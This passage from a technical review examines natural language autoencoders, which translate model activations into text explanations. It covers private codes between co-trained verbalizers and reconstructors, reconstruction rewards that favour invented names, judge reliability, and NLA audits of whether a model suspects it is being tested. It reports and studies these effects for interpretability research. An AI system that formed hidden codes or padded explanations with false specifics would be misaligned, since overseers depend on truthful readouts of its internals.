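Whether a claim is grounded is a separate question from whether it is true. Dingeto studied both in a small artificial setting where the correct answers were known. Small language models learned to write stories from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain either of the last two.

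In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's explanation, Mia is at a market with a mirror, and she later paints and finds a shell. Four of the explanation's five details are wrong, but its reconstruction score was 0.94.

The table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed single words. The true and grounded example, "forest", comes from a second model that Dingeto trained to keep such details readable.

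| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "forest" (0.32) | "Mia" (0.01) |
| **False** | "market" (0.10) | "shell" (0.00) |

The reconstructor ignores the false detail "shell" but relies on "market", which is also false. It must have learned to connect "market" with some other property of the activation. The word "paint" shows this even more clearly, because changing it lowered the score by 0.14 even though the activation could not yet contain information about Mia's activity.

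Dingeto calls such wording a private code when its meaning holds only between the verbalizer and reconstructor that were trained together. A code can form without intent, because any association that lowers the error can serve, as in the swap of Paris and Rome. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. In the affected slots, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

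An independent reconstructor can expose a code. Dingeto trained one without using the verbalizer's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims that had been grounded mostly stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor were simply worse, fewer of the true claims should have stayed grounded too.

### Looking for codes in released NLAs

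It is less clear whether larger NLAs have private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï had another model rewrite explanations from the released Qwen NLA. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. However, one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

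These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact phrasing. They would probably miss a code like "market", because a paraphrase would normally still mention a market, and a French translation would only change the word to *marché*. Finding such a code requires changing the claim and checking whether it is true, or giving the explanation to an independent reconstructor.

Anurin, whose results Denamganaï summarises, gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the swap lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may therefore be specific to each pair of verbalizer and reconstructor. The two models' activations may also differ in content, which would produce a loss even if no pair shared a private code.

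### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward increased, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit stayed about the same. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead. While the target model trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen content from its activations. The training loss is

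$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the predictors count. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear predictor can read. Researchers know the right answers from the text, so no explanation is involved at this stage and no code can develop in one.

This worked almost perfectly in the artificial stories. New probes could read all the chosen content, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs then reported that content correctly nearly every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The NLAs still made up the activity and the ending, but those false claims were ungrounded.

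The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Dingeto chose 64 common words for it to keep readable. When an NLA was trained on the resulting model, 44–46% of the words it reported were correct, compared with 6% or less for NLAs trained on ordinary versions of the model.

Probes did better than the explanations. When a probe checked the NLA's claims against the activation, it scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. This suggests using the explanation to propose claims and a probe to check them. But the advantage held only for the 64 chosen words and disappeared for the next 64.

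RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Most of the experiments used a single run, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as large as those companies audit. Even if it does, the model doesn't necessarily use a detail just because it is readable. In Dingeto's tests, replacing the activation that contained the chosen content hardly changed the model's behaviour.

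### What the score can still support

A false claim can still convey correct information about the theme, for example by naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. The deletion experiment described earlier also counts in the score's favour, because removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones.

Šekrst and Geld interpret that experiment differently. Deleting a related false claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, so they argue that claims help the reconstructor by being close to the text, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. This seems right. Closeness is still useful to a reader who only wants to know the text's subject, but it is little help to one who needs to know which king the text mentions.

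Even for themes, the score is only indirect evidence, because much of it can come from the last few words. Chalnev independently developed a similar method and reports in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) that its descriptions were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation. Yet these descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

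The reconstruction score can also rise while explanations lose useful information. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 iterations each. Results on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. The researchers suspect that the limited space was being taken up by other information that was more useful for reconstruction but less useful to an auditor.

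Denamganaï proposes testing NLAs on pairs of explanations that differ in one claim, and adding such pairs to their training. A small probe trained on the reconstructor's output may also help. It distinguished original explanations from superficially altered ones with a score of 0.903, where 0.5 is chance, while cosine similarity, the usual measure, scored 0.533. Denamganaï has not yet tested the probe on explanations with a false claim.

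## Human raters and model judges

A person who reads an explanation beside its source text can often tell whether a sentence in it is true, which cannot be determined with a reconstructor. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model to grade explanations and have people check a sample of the grades, or none. The results depend heavily on what the raters were asked.

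### What a rater can judge

A rater can judge whether an explanation is plausible, whether it fits the source text, and whether it is useful. An explanation is plausible if it reads well and makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the text. It fits if the text supports its claims. It is useful if it helps a reader do something, such as answer a question about the text.

Only fit measures how accurate an explanation's themes and details are. Whether themes or details matter more for usefulness depends on the task. Plausibility is weak evidence that either is accurate, especially the details, because an invented name can look as natural as a real one.

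Lek and colleagues used a separate judge for each of these jobs and gave it only the material it needed. The writing judge was not given the source text about Jonn Hart, but it still flagged the explanation for giving one man several incompatible names. If the explanation had used "Kristopher Ellis" each time, there would have been no such contradiction to flag.

Explanations can also be useful even when a judge finds most of their claims unsupported by the source text. Given only explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a judge picked a text's true continuation out of ten candidates 98% of the time, although the source-support judge rejected about 93% of that NLA's claims.

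### Human ratings of features

In many human studies, raters judge whether a feature has a clear explanation at all, not whether a particular explanation is true. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared a new design of sparse autoencoder with the standard one. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another. With a small exception, they did not know where a feature came from. They rated whether the feature's behaviour had an explanation, especially on its strongest examples, as yes (2 points), maybe (1) or no (0). The new design averaged 0.13 points higher (90% interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06), so the result was inconclusive. Each feature had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

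*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used a similar blind setup, in which each of five raters judged one feature from each of 81 sparse autoencoders. The raters saw examples from each feature's whole range of activity and decided whether the feature responded mostly to one thing. They rated the three autoencoder designs about equally. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 features per autoencoder together, so the study again gives no measure of agreement between raters. The paper warns that raters may be overconfident about features with several meanings and may miss abstract ones.

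In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers wrote a description of each feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, and two sets of features that the researchers had linked to particular tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5. The crowdworkers also rated each feature's semantic complexity, but that rating doesn't measure whether the details of a description are right.

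*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested ways of generating pictures that show what a feature responds to. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four pictures for 100 features without knowing which method had made each set. The same method came first with the people and with both models. The study measured agreement by converting the raters' descriptions into lists of numbers and checking how close these were. This measure would probably place "a Korean king" near "King Jungjong", so it is better at measuring agreement on themes than on details.

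Comparisons of human-written and machine-written explanations have given mixed results. OpenAI concluded in 2023 that even GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. A year later, EleutherAI found that language models and people explained sparse autoencoder features about equally well, though the human explanations came from one person and covered 35 features. The models were newer, and features are often easier to describe than neurons. No equivalent test exists for a single activation, because a person can't read its numbers and could only summarise the source text.

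### Ratings against the strongest examples

People who rate a given explanation have usually seen only the inputs that activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, so a correct but very broad theme gets a perfect score. For example, raters who see only dogs and cats will accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, designed a crowd study without this flaw. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 images at a time and asked them to select those that contained the concept named in an explanation. They then estimated how strongly these answers correlated with the neuron's activity over a whole collection of images. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation, so the study mostly used images that activated the neuron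 and that SigLIP, a vision model, scored as likely to contain the concept. It then weighted the answers to correct for this selection.

In the final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), three workers labelled each of 180 images per neuron, at a cost of about $2.20 per explanation. The study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.21, when the researchers combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's predictions. The two methods that rely on large language models scored 0.10 and 0.11. The researchers suggest this is partly because these methods look only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and so write overly specific explanations.

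Linear Explanations had learned from SigLIP's labels, so including SigLIP in the grading may have favoured it. Without SigLIP's predictions, it still scored highest on both models, but its lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was no longer statistically significant on either.

The workers often disagreed. The study reports Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

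$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.19 for one model and 0.27 for the other. In a smaller test with unambiguous concepts it was 0.40 for the workers and 0.77 for three of the authors.

Kappa also falls when a concept is rare. In the first version of the study, the workers' error rate in the small test was about 13%. Two raters who each make random errors at that rate agree on 77% of images, however common the concept is. But their kappa is 0.55 if half the images contain the concept and 0.30 if one in ten does. Kappa would also be lower for detail claims, because only a minority of them are true.

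Human raters are not necessarily more accurate than a model. In the small test, SigLIP alone estimated the correlations about as well as 800 crowd answers per neuron did. Crowdworkers may also favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, which is a particular concern for names and technical details.

None of these studies asked people to rate themes and details separately.

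### Checking a model judge against people

A model judge can match people on most answers and still give explanations different scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's work on 30 features, each making 450 predictions about when a feature would be active. GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74. Each person made an average of 15 predictions per feature, so one or two different answers could noticeably change a feature's score.

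In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of 40 feature explanations. The system's pass-or-fail score matched one researcher on 38 and the other on 37, so the researchers agreed with each other on at least 35. The score's agreement with both researchers supports using it to measure plausibility, but experts can find a wrong explanation plausible.

For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked two of their graders by hand. One grader decided whether an explanation showed that the model suspected a test. It had to distinguish references to a test, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", from mere descriptions of the task, such as "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". Two authors graded 186 explanations and agreed with it 97% of the time. This agreement is less impressive if most of the explanations belonged to one category. For example,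 if nine out of ten made no reference to a test, a grader that always answered "no" would agree 90% of the time.

The other grader, Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether an audit report had found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's decisions matched theirs. They then used the rubric unchanged for all the audits. Because they fitted the rubric to those 22 reports, the match doesn't show how well the grader does on new ones.

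Neither check covers the labeling of claims as themes, entities or details, or the verdicts on those claims. For these, the researchers say only that Haiku 4.5 is generally reliable despite occasional errors. Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation.

### Three judges with different rules

The main measurements of false claims in NLA explanations come from three judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the Opus 4.6 NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 graded the NLAs in the experiment with false summaries, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded several open-model NLAs for Lek and colleagues.

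| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Verifiable claims | One or two claims per sentence | Distinct atomic claims |
| Verdict | Truth, with relatedness recorded separately | Score from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit | Supported, contradicted, unsupported or not assessed |
| Specificity labels | Theme, entity or detail | None | None |
| Left out | Claims that the text can't verify | Claims whose truth the judge can't determine | Predictions and claims about hidden computation |

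Only Haiku's labels make it possible to calculate separate rates for themes and details. Opus 4.8 returned only a list of scores, so a person who disagreed with a score would have to guess which claim it referred to. DeepSeek's required quotations help a person check most verdicts, but "unsupported" verdicts have no quotation, so a person has to search the text again to see whether the judge overlooked support for the claim.

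These rules can greatly change a rate. Suppose an explanation makes 12 claims. The text supports four and contradicts two, which are near misses such as naming the wrong king of the right dynasty. Three are claims about the text that it neither supports nor contradicts, two are predictions, and one is about what the model is thinking.

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim needs support | 4 of 12 | 33% |
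| Exclude predictions and the claim about thinking | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Also skip claims that the text doesn't settle | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Also give half credit for near misses | 5 of 6 | 83% |

The explanation is the same in every row, so a study that reports 67% did not necessarily test a better tool than one that reports 44%.

The studies also graded different material. Explanations from the Claude NLAs run to about 500 tokens, while the open-model explanations in the other two studies had at most 150. Lek and colleagues averaged over 12 sets of texts with equal weight, and the others used samples of documents like those in training data. Similar figures from different studies aren't comparable either. Opus 4.8 rated 7.6% of claims plausible for one Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and DeepSeek rated 7.4% supported for another, but the texts and rules also differed. To compare tools, one judge with one set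 of rules should grade all of them on the same texts.

Even then, a judge's mistakes can distort low rates. If $q$ is the true share of supported claims, $f$ the share of false claims that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of true claims that it rejects, the judge will report

$$r = q(1-m) + (1-q)f.$$

With $f$ and $m$ both at 5%, a true rate of 24% appears as 26.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 1% appears as 5.9%. If people grade a random sample of the same claims, researchers can estimate $f$ and $m$ and solve for $q$:

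$$q = \frac{r-f}{1-f-m}.$$

The error rates may differ between themes and details, so the sample should include enough claims of each kind.

### A rating protocol

The following procedure would give separate human ratings of themes and details.

1. Extract the claims in the same way for every tool, remove anything that identifies the tool, and shuffle the order. NLA explanations tend to keep the short paragraphs and bold headings of the summaries they were trained on, so the formatting has to go too.
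2. Pair some explanations with the wrong source text, without telling the raters. Use unrelated texts for some of these controls and closely related texts for others.
3. Have two raters independently label each claim as theme, entity or detail from its wording, before they see any source text.
4. Show them the text and ask for a verdict of supported, contradicted or unsupported, with a quotation for the first two. Count predictions and claims about the model's thinking separately.
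5. Calculate agreement at each level, both for the labels and for the verdicts. Then have a third person settle the disagreements.
6. Report the accuracy at each level for real and mismatched pairs, with the number of claims and a confidence interval.

Grading explanations against the wrong texts shows how often a claim fits a text by chance. If the right texts supported 60% of theme claims and closely related texts supported 50%, most of the themes would be too broad to tell the texts apart. Raters should mark details as supported much less often on the wrong texts. If they don't, they are probably accepting claims without checking them.

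A study of usefulness also needs a condition with no explanation. In Lek and colleagues' test with pairs of similar texts, late in training, the right explanation raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 nats compared with no explanation, while the other text's explanation lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. Most of the gap between the two came from the wrong explanation lowering the score, so comparing only those two would make the right explanation look more helpful than it was.

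Raters should be able to follow the source texts and should have practised on examples. The gap in kappa between the authors and the crowdworkers in *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that careful raters are worth the extra cost, though authors also know the task unusually well.

### How much 50 detail claims can show

Suppose two raters grade 50 detail claims. Both mark 10 as supported and 36 as not supported, and they disagree on the other four, with each rater marking two of them as supported. They agree on 92% of the claims. Each rater marks 12 claims (24%) as supported, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.24^2 + 0.76^2 = 0.635$. Kappa is then $(0.92 - 0.635)/(1 - 0.635) = 0.78$.

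A third person accepts two of the four disputed claims, which leaves 12 supported out of 50, a detail accuracy of 24%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.24$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, this gives

$$\frac{0.278 \pm 0.124}{1.077},$$

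or about 14% to 37%. A sample of this size could separate details from themes if theme accuracy were around 64%, as for the Opus 4.6 NLA. It could not separate details from entities at 28%. With 200 claims and the same accuracy, the interval would narrow to between 19% and 30%, which still includes 28%.

The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same explanation are often right or wrong together. If the 50 claims came from ten explanations with five each, and the correlation between verdicts within an explanation were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as $50/(1 + 4 \times 0.2) \approx 28$ independent claims. The interval would widen to between 12% and 42%. Taking one detail claim from each of 50 explanations would avoid this, but the raters would have more to read.

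## Why details are invented and how training changes the balance

Most of the false claims in NLA explanations are there before reconstruction training begins. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge rated only 21% of the normal NLA's claims plausible when the NLA had been trained only on Claude's summaries. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, 78–84% of the claims in the finished explanations were unsupported or contradicted, but reinforcement learning had added at most about 11 percentage points of that. So the reconstruction reward may make invention worse, but it can't be the main cause.

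### Details that the activation lacks

A language model doesn't need to keep a name in every activation, because its attention modules can fetch the name from an earlier token when it becomes relevant. Dingeto calls the resulting absence a storage gap. The main evidence is that linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as often as the gist. But the model's output layer picked up such facts from late-layer activations when it predicted the next token, so those activations contain at least some of them in a form the model can use.

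A detail can also be in the network but outside the activation being explained. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the ordinary NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these six models. Information is also spread across tokens. In Dingeto's tests, averaging activations over many positions raised the probes' recovery of the gist from about 18% to about 50%.

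### Details that the verbalizer misreads

Sometimes the activation contains a detail but the explanation states it incorrectly. Dingeto found this readout gap in artificial marketplace texts, where probes could read certain details 55–72% of the time but the NLAs stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Results also varied a lot between training runs. One detail that probes could read perfectly was correct in 44% of explanations in the worst run and 96% in the best. These models were tiny, so the gap may differ in size in the models that companies audit.

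### Guesses based on the theme

If an activation conveys a Korean dynasty but not the king's name, a verbalizer can still name a likely king from its general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues list such prior knowledge as a possible cause of invented details, along with limited training data and a poor match between the activation and the model that decodes it.

Even a verbalizer that reads the activation perfectly would invent some details in this way. Suppose an activation narrows the king down to four candidates with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. NLAs normally choose words at random in proportion to their probability, so the chance of naming the right king is

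$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30.$$

Always choosing the most likely king would raise the share of correct names to 40%, so most would still be wrong. The verbalizer could avoid the error only by leaving the name out or marking it as a guess.

Dingeto's artificial stories are a nearly pure case of guessing. The activation could not contain the later activity or the ending, but the NLAs produced confident descriptions of both in every run, and these were right no more often than chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider guessing a general weakness of verbalizers, which might infer and describe things the activation does not encode. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

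### Summaries that teach the verbalizer to quote

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries under instructions to be "specific and precise" and to describe the very end of the text. The verbalizer learned to reproduce these summaries word by word without seeing the text. If a summary names a king and the verbalizer writes "a king", it has failed to match the summary. Over many examples, it learns to put a name in that position, whether or not the activation contains one.

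A verbalizer learns such habits easily, as the added sentence about Carthage showed. Activation oracles aren't trained on these summaries, yet they invented nearly all the patients' names in the clinical test, so the wording of the instructions can't be the whole explanation. But oracles also learn from answers whose writers knew the text. A direct test would be to start an NLA from summaries that contain only themes and check whether reinforcement learning brings back the names and quotations.

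### False wording that helps reconstruction

Reinforcement learning can preserve an invented name that helps the reconstructor. An unusual name of two or three tokens can distinguish one activation from thousands of others, which a phrase such as "formal style" cannot do.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* repeated its replacement test on Anthropic's public NLAs and found a stronger effect than in the author's own NLA. Replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.394, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.103. In one explanation from the author's NLA, changing specifics such as "Bing Maps" and "Redmond, WA" lowered the FVE by 0.89, while changing the theme from geography software to financial accounting lowered it by only 0.003. The reward therefore favors explanations that include specifics, without directly favoring correct ones.

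### Three judges with different material

Lek and colleagues studied how this reward affects explanations as a whole. The table shows what each of their three judges receives and scores.

| Judge | Receives | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The explanation and a question with possible answers | Whether a reader without the text can answer |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | Whether the text supports each claim |
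| Writing | The explanation only | Defects in clarity, coherence and economy |

The utility judge has three jobs. It classifies 1,344 texts in 12 tasks, such as identifying the topic, sentiment or tense, or checking whether a certain name is present. It picks the text's true continuation from ten candidates. For 248 real conversations, it predicts whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification. The writing judge must quote each defect, and the defect counts only if the quoted words appear exactly in the explanation.

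A judge can answer many of these questions correctly from the topic alone. Lek and colleagues therefore added the test with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which they call hard negatives. The score increases with how much more the right explanation helps the judge than the other text's explanation does.

The researchers built 658 such pairs by finding texts with similar wording, then wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. They asked every question with the answers in both orders, in case the judge was biased toward a particular letter. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. Identifying only the shared topic doesn't raise the score, so training adds information about the particular text.

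The gain for a reader is smaller because these figures also include the harm done by the wrong explanation. Without an explanation, the judge gave the correct answer about a 50% probability. The right explanation raised this to a typical value of 60–67% at the start of training and 68–82% late in training.

### Useful explanations with mostly false claims

Anthropic's four released NLAs all scored well on usefulness and badly on source support. The table gives percentages, except for behaviour, which is an F1 score averaged over the three possible responses.

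| NLA for | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

These results are compatible because most of the questions don't depend on the invented details. A judge can pick the right continuation out of ten if the explanation gives the theme and the last few words, even if every name in it is wrong. So the high scores are good evidence that explanations get the theme and the end of the text right, but weak evidence that any particular name is correct.

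In their own training runs, Lek and colleagues followed an index that combines assertion risk $R$, the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, with the number of writing defects per explanation, $D$:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right].$$

The index starts at 1 when reinforcement learning begins. Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus (an open Swiss model) and 0.96 for Gemma, so explanations tended to get worse as reconstruction improved.

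The correlations are less striking than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during a training run will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The index also reflects how the explanations are written more than whether they are true. Writing defects rose by 0.71–1.00 per explanation to around 1.5, so they at least roughly doubled. Assertion risk started at around 70% and rose by at most about 11 points, or about a sixth of its starting value.

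### Flow-NLA and the four directions

An ordinary reconstructor returns a single activation for each explanation. If several activations fit the explanation, the best it can do is point in their average direction. With all activations scaled to length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit explanation $z$. Lek and colleagues point out that an explanation can rule out many activations without changing this average, and it then earns nothing for the extra information.

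Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. The true one points right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four without an explanation. The lowest expected error is therefore 2 in both cases.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor an easier task, in which a partial clue can help. It adds random noise to the true activation and has the reconstructor estimate the original from the noisy version and the explanation. In the paper's example, the true activation is "right", at $(1, 0)$, and its noisy version is at $(0.55, 0.5)$ after rescaling, almost as close to "up" at $(0, 1)$ as to "right". Without the explanation, the best estimate is a compromise at about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. With the explanation "horizontal", the best estimate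 is about $(0.91, 0)$, and the error falls to 0.008.

The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Moderate noise matters most, because with very little noise the activation is already visible and the explanation adds nothing, and with pure noise the task is again to guess the average. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about $\ln 2$, the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

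Real activations have thousands of dimensions and will rarely cancel out so neatly. The example proves that the ordinary reward can miss useful information, but not that it often does.

### Results and limits of Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trained an ordinary NLA and a Flow-NLA for each of three models. All columns except writing defects are percentages, and behaviour is again an F1 score.

| Model and method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Tokens in such claims | Writing defects | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour |
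|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7 | 68.3 | 1.63 | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow | 71.9 | 54.7 | 0.99 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 77.8 | 44.2 | 1.38 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow | 60.8 | 33.8 | 0.89 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 81.3 | 41.5 | 1.50 | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow | 72.8 | 38.9 | 0.75 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 |

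Flow-NLA made fewer false claims for every model and lost little usefulness, apart from four points on behaviour for Apertus. Gemma improved most, but 60.8% of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted, instead of 77.8%. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the rise in false claims that reinforcement learning causes, but did not remove those that were there at the start.

It isn't clear why the method works. The argument about four directions explains why Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but a false name can carry information under either the old or the new reward. Flow-NLA also changes how the reconstructor first learns and scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, so the noise task may not be the only reason the method works. Lek and colleagues add that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can conclude about the cause.

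The study also did not grade themes and details separately, so Flow-NLA may get more details right or just mention fewer of them. Its explanations for Qwen and Gemma were slightly less misleading when paired with the wrong text, which could be a small sign that it mentions fewer details.

### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for truth itself. They took three finished NLAs for Qwen3-8B and trained each for 50 more iterations with Claude Opus 4.8 as an extra judge. The judge received the source text, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of explanations, and scored each explanation from 1 to 9. It checked claims about the text against the source and predictions against the continuations. With $s$ as the judge's score, the reward became

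$$r = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}.$$

The researchers set $\beta$ so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, and phased it in over the first 25 iterations.

The scoring rules were meant to discourage empty statements. Specific and correct claims raised the score most, false ones lowered it a lot, and vague ones barely raised it. Claims that the judge couldn't check, such as claims about the model's thinking, had no effect.

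This short phase made claims about the text more accurate without the vagueness that came from penalising false claims throughout training. A second example shows how vague explanations became under constant supervision. The source is an album description that ends with the tags "indie, folk, psychedelic". The ordinary NLA placed it on a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC" and mentioned a song called "Golden boy", neither of which is in the passage. The NLA with constant supervision called it a "music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements".

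A simple calculation suggests why vagueness is tempting. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a false one costs $c$ points, and silence earns nothing. Stating a detail that is right with probability $p$ then pays off on average only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a false detail loses as many points as a correct one gains, the verbalizer should include only details that are more than 50% likely to be right. The Opus 4.6 NLA's detail accuracy is 24%, so it would do best to leave out the average detail. If a false detail lost only a third as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold would fall to 25%. The size of the penalty therefore sets the balance between accuracy and coverage, and longer training gives the verbalizer more time to adapt to it.

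Accuracy alone can't show whether a truth reward has helped. If an explanation goes from four true claims out of twelve to four out of five, it keeps all its correct information and loses seven false claims. If it goes to two out of two, its accuracy is perfect but half of the correct information is gone. Apart from the reduced sensitivity to artificially added concepts, the short phase caused no meaningful decline on Bazzani and Mossing's other evaluations, which suggests that the explanations kept most of their coverage.

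The forum post on fixing rewards describes a check that takes less compute and needs no judge. It adds a reward for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% on texts outside the training data, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. Model judges preferred the new explanations 84% of the time.

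If the result holds up, it suggests that some of the missing names were already in the activation, and that the false ones aren't needed for reconstruction. But a verbalizer could also raise the share by mentioning only common numbers or by naming fewer things. As with anchor F1, a matching name doesn't make the claim around it true. The author tested only one model.

### Whether training increases false claims

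Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while their Claude NLAs trained. They concluded that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage invention directly. They thought training might even have reduced invention, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The rate of false claims rose in open models, both in Lek and colleagues' three runs and in the normal run by Zhang and Turner, where plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

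Differences in judging could account for some of this, since each group used its own judge and its own rules for which claims to count. But each group applied the same rules throughout its run, so a strict judge would explain a high rate better than it would explain a rate that rose during the run.

The share of unsupported claims could rise because the mix of claims changed, even if no kind of claim became less accurate. Suppose 60% of theme claims and 15% of all other claims are supported. If a third of the claims are about themes, 30% of all claims are supported. The share of theme claims would have to drop to a ninth for that figure to fall to 20%. A change that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

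The shorter length limit for the open models may contribute to such a change. A shorter limit strengthens the incentive to replace general description with names and quotations, which help the reconstructor more per word. Model size may also matter. Among the released NLAs, those for the two largest models had the lowest rates of false claims, but this comparison doesn't show how the rates changed during training.

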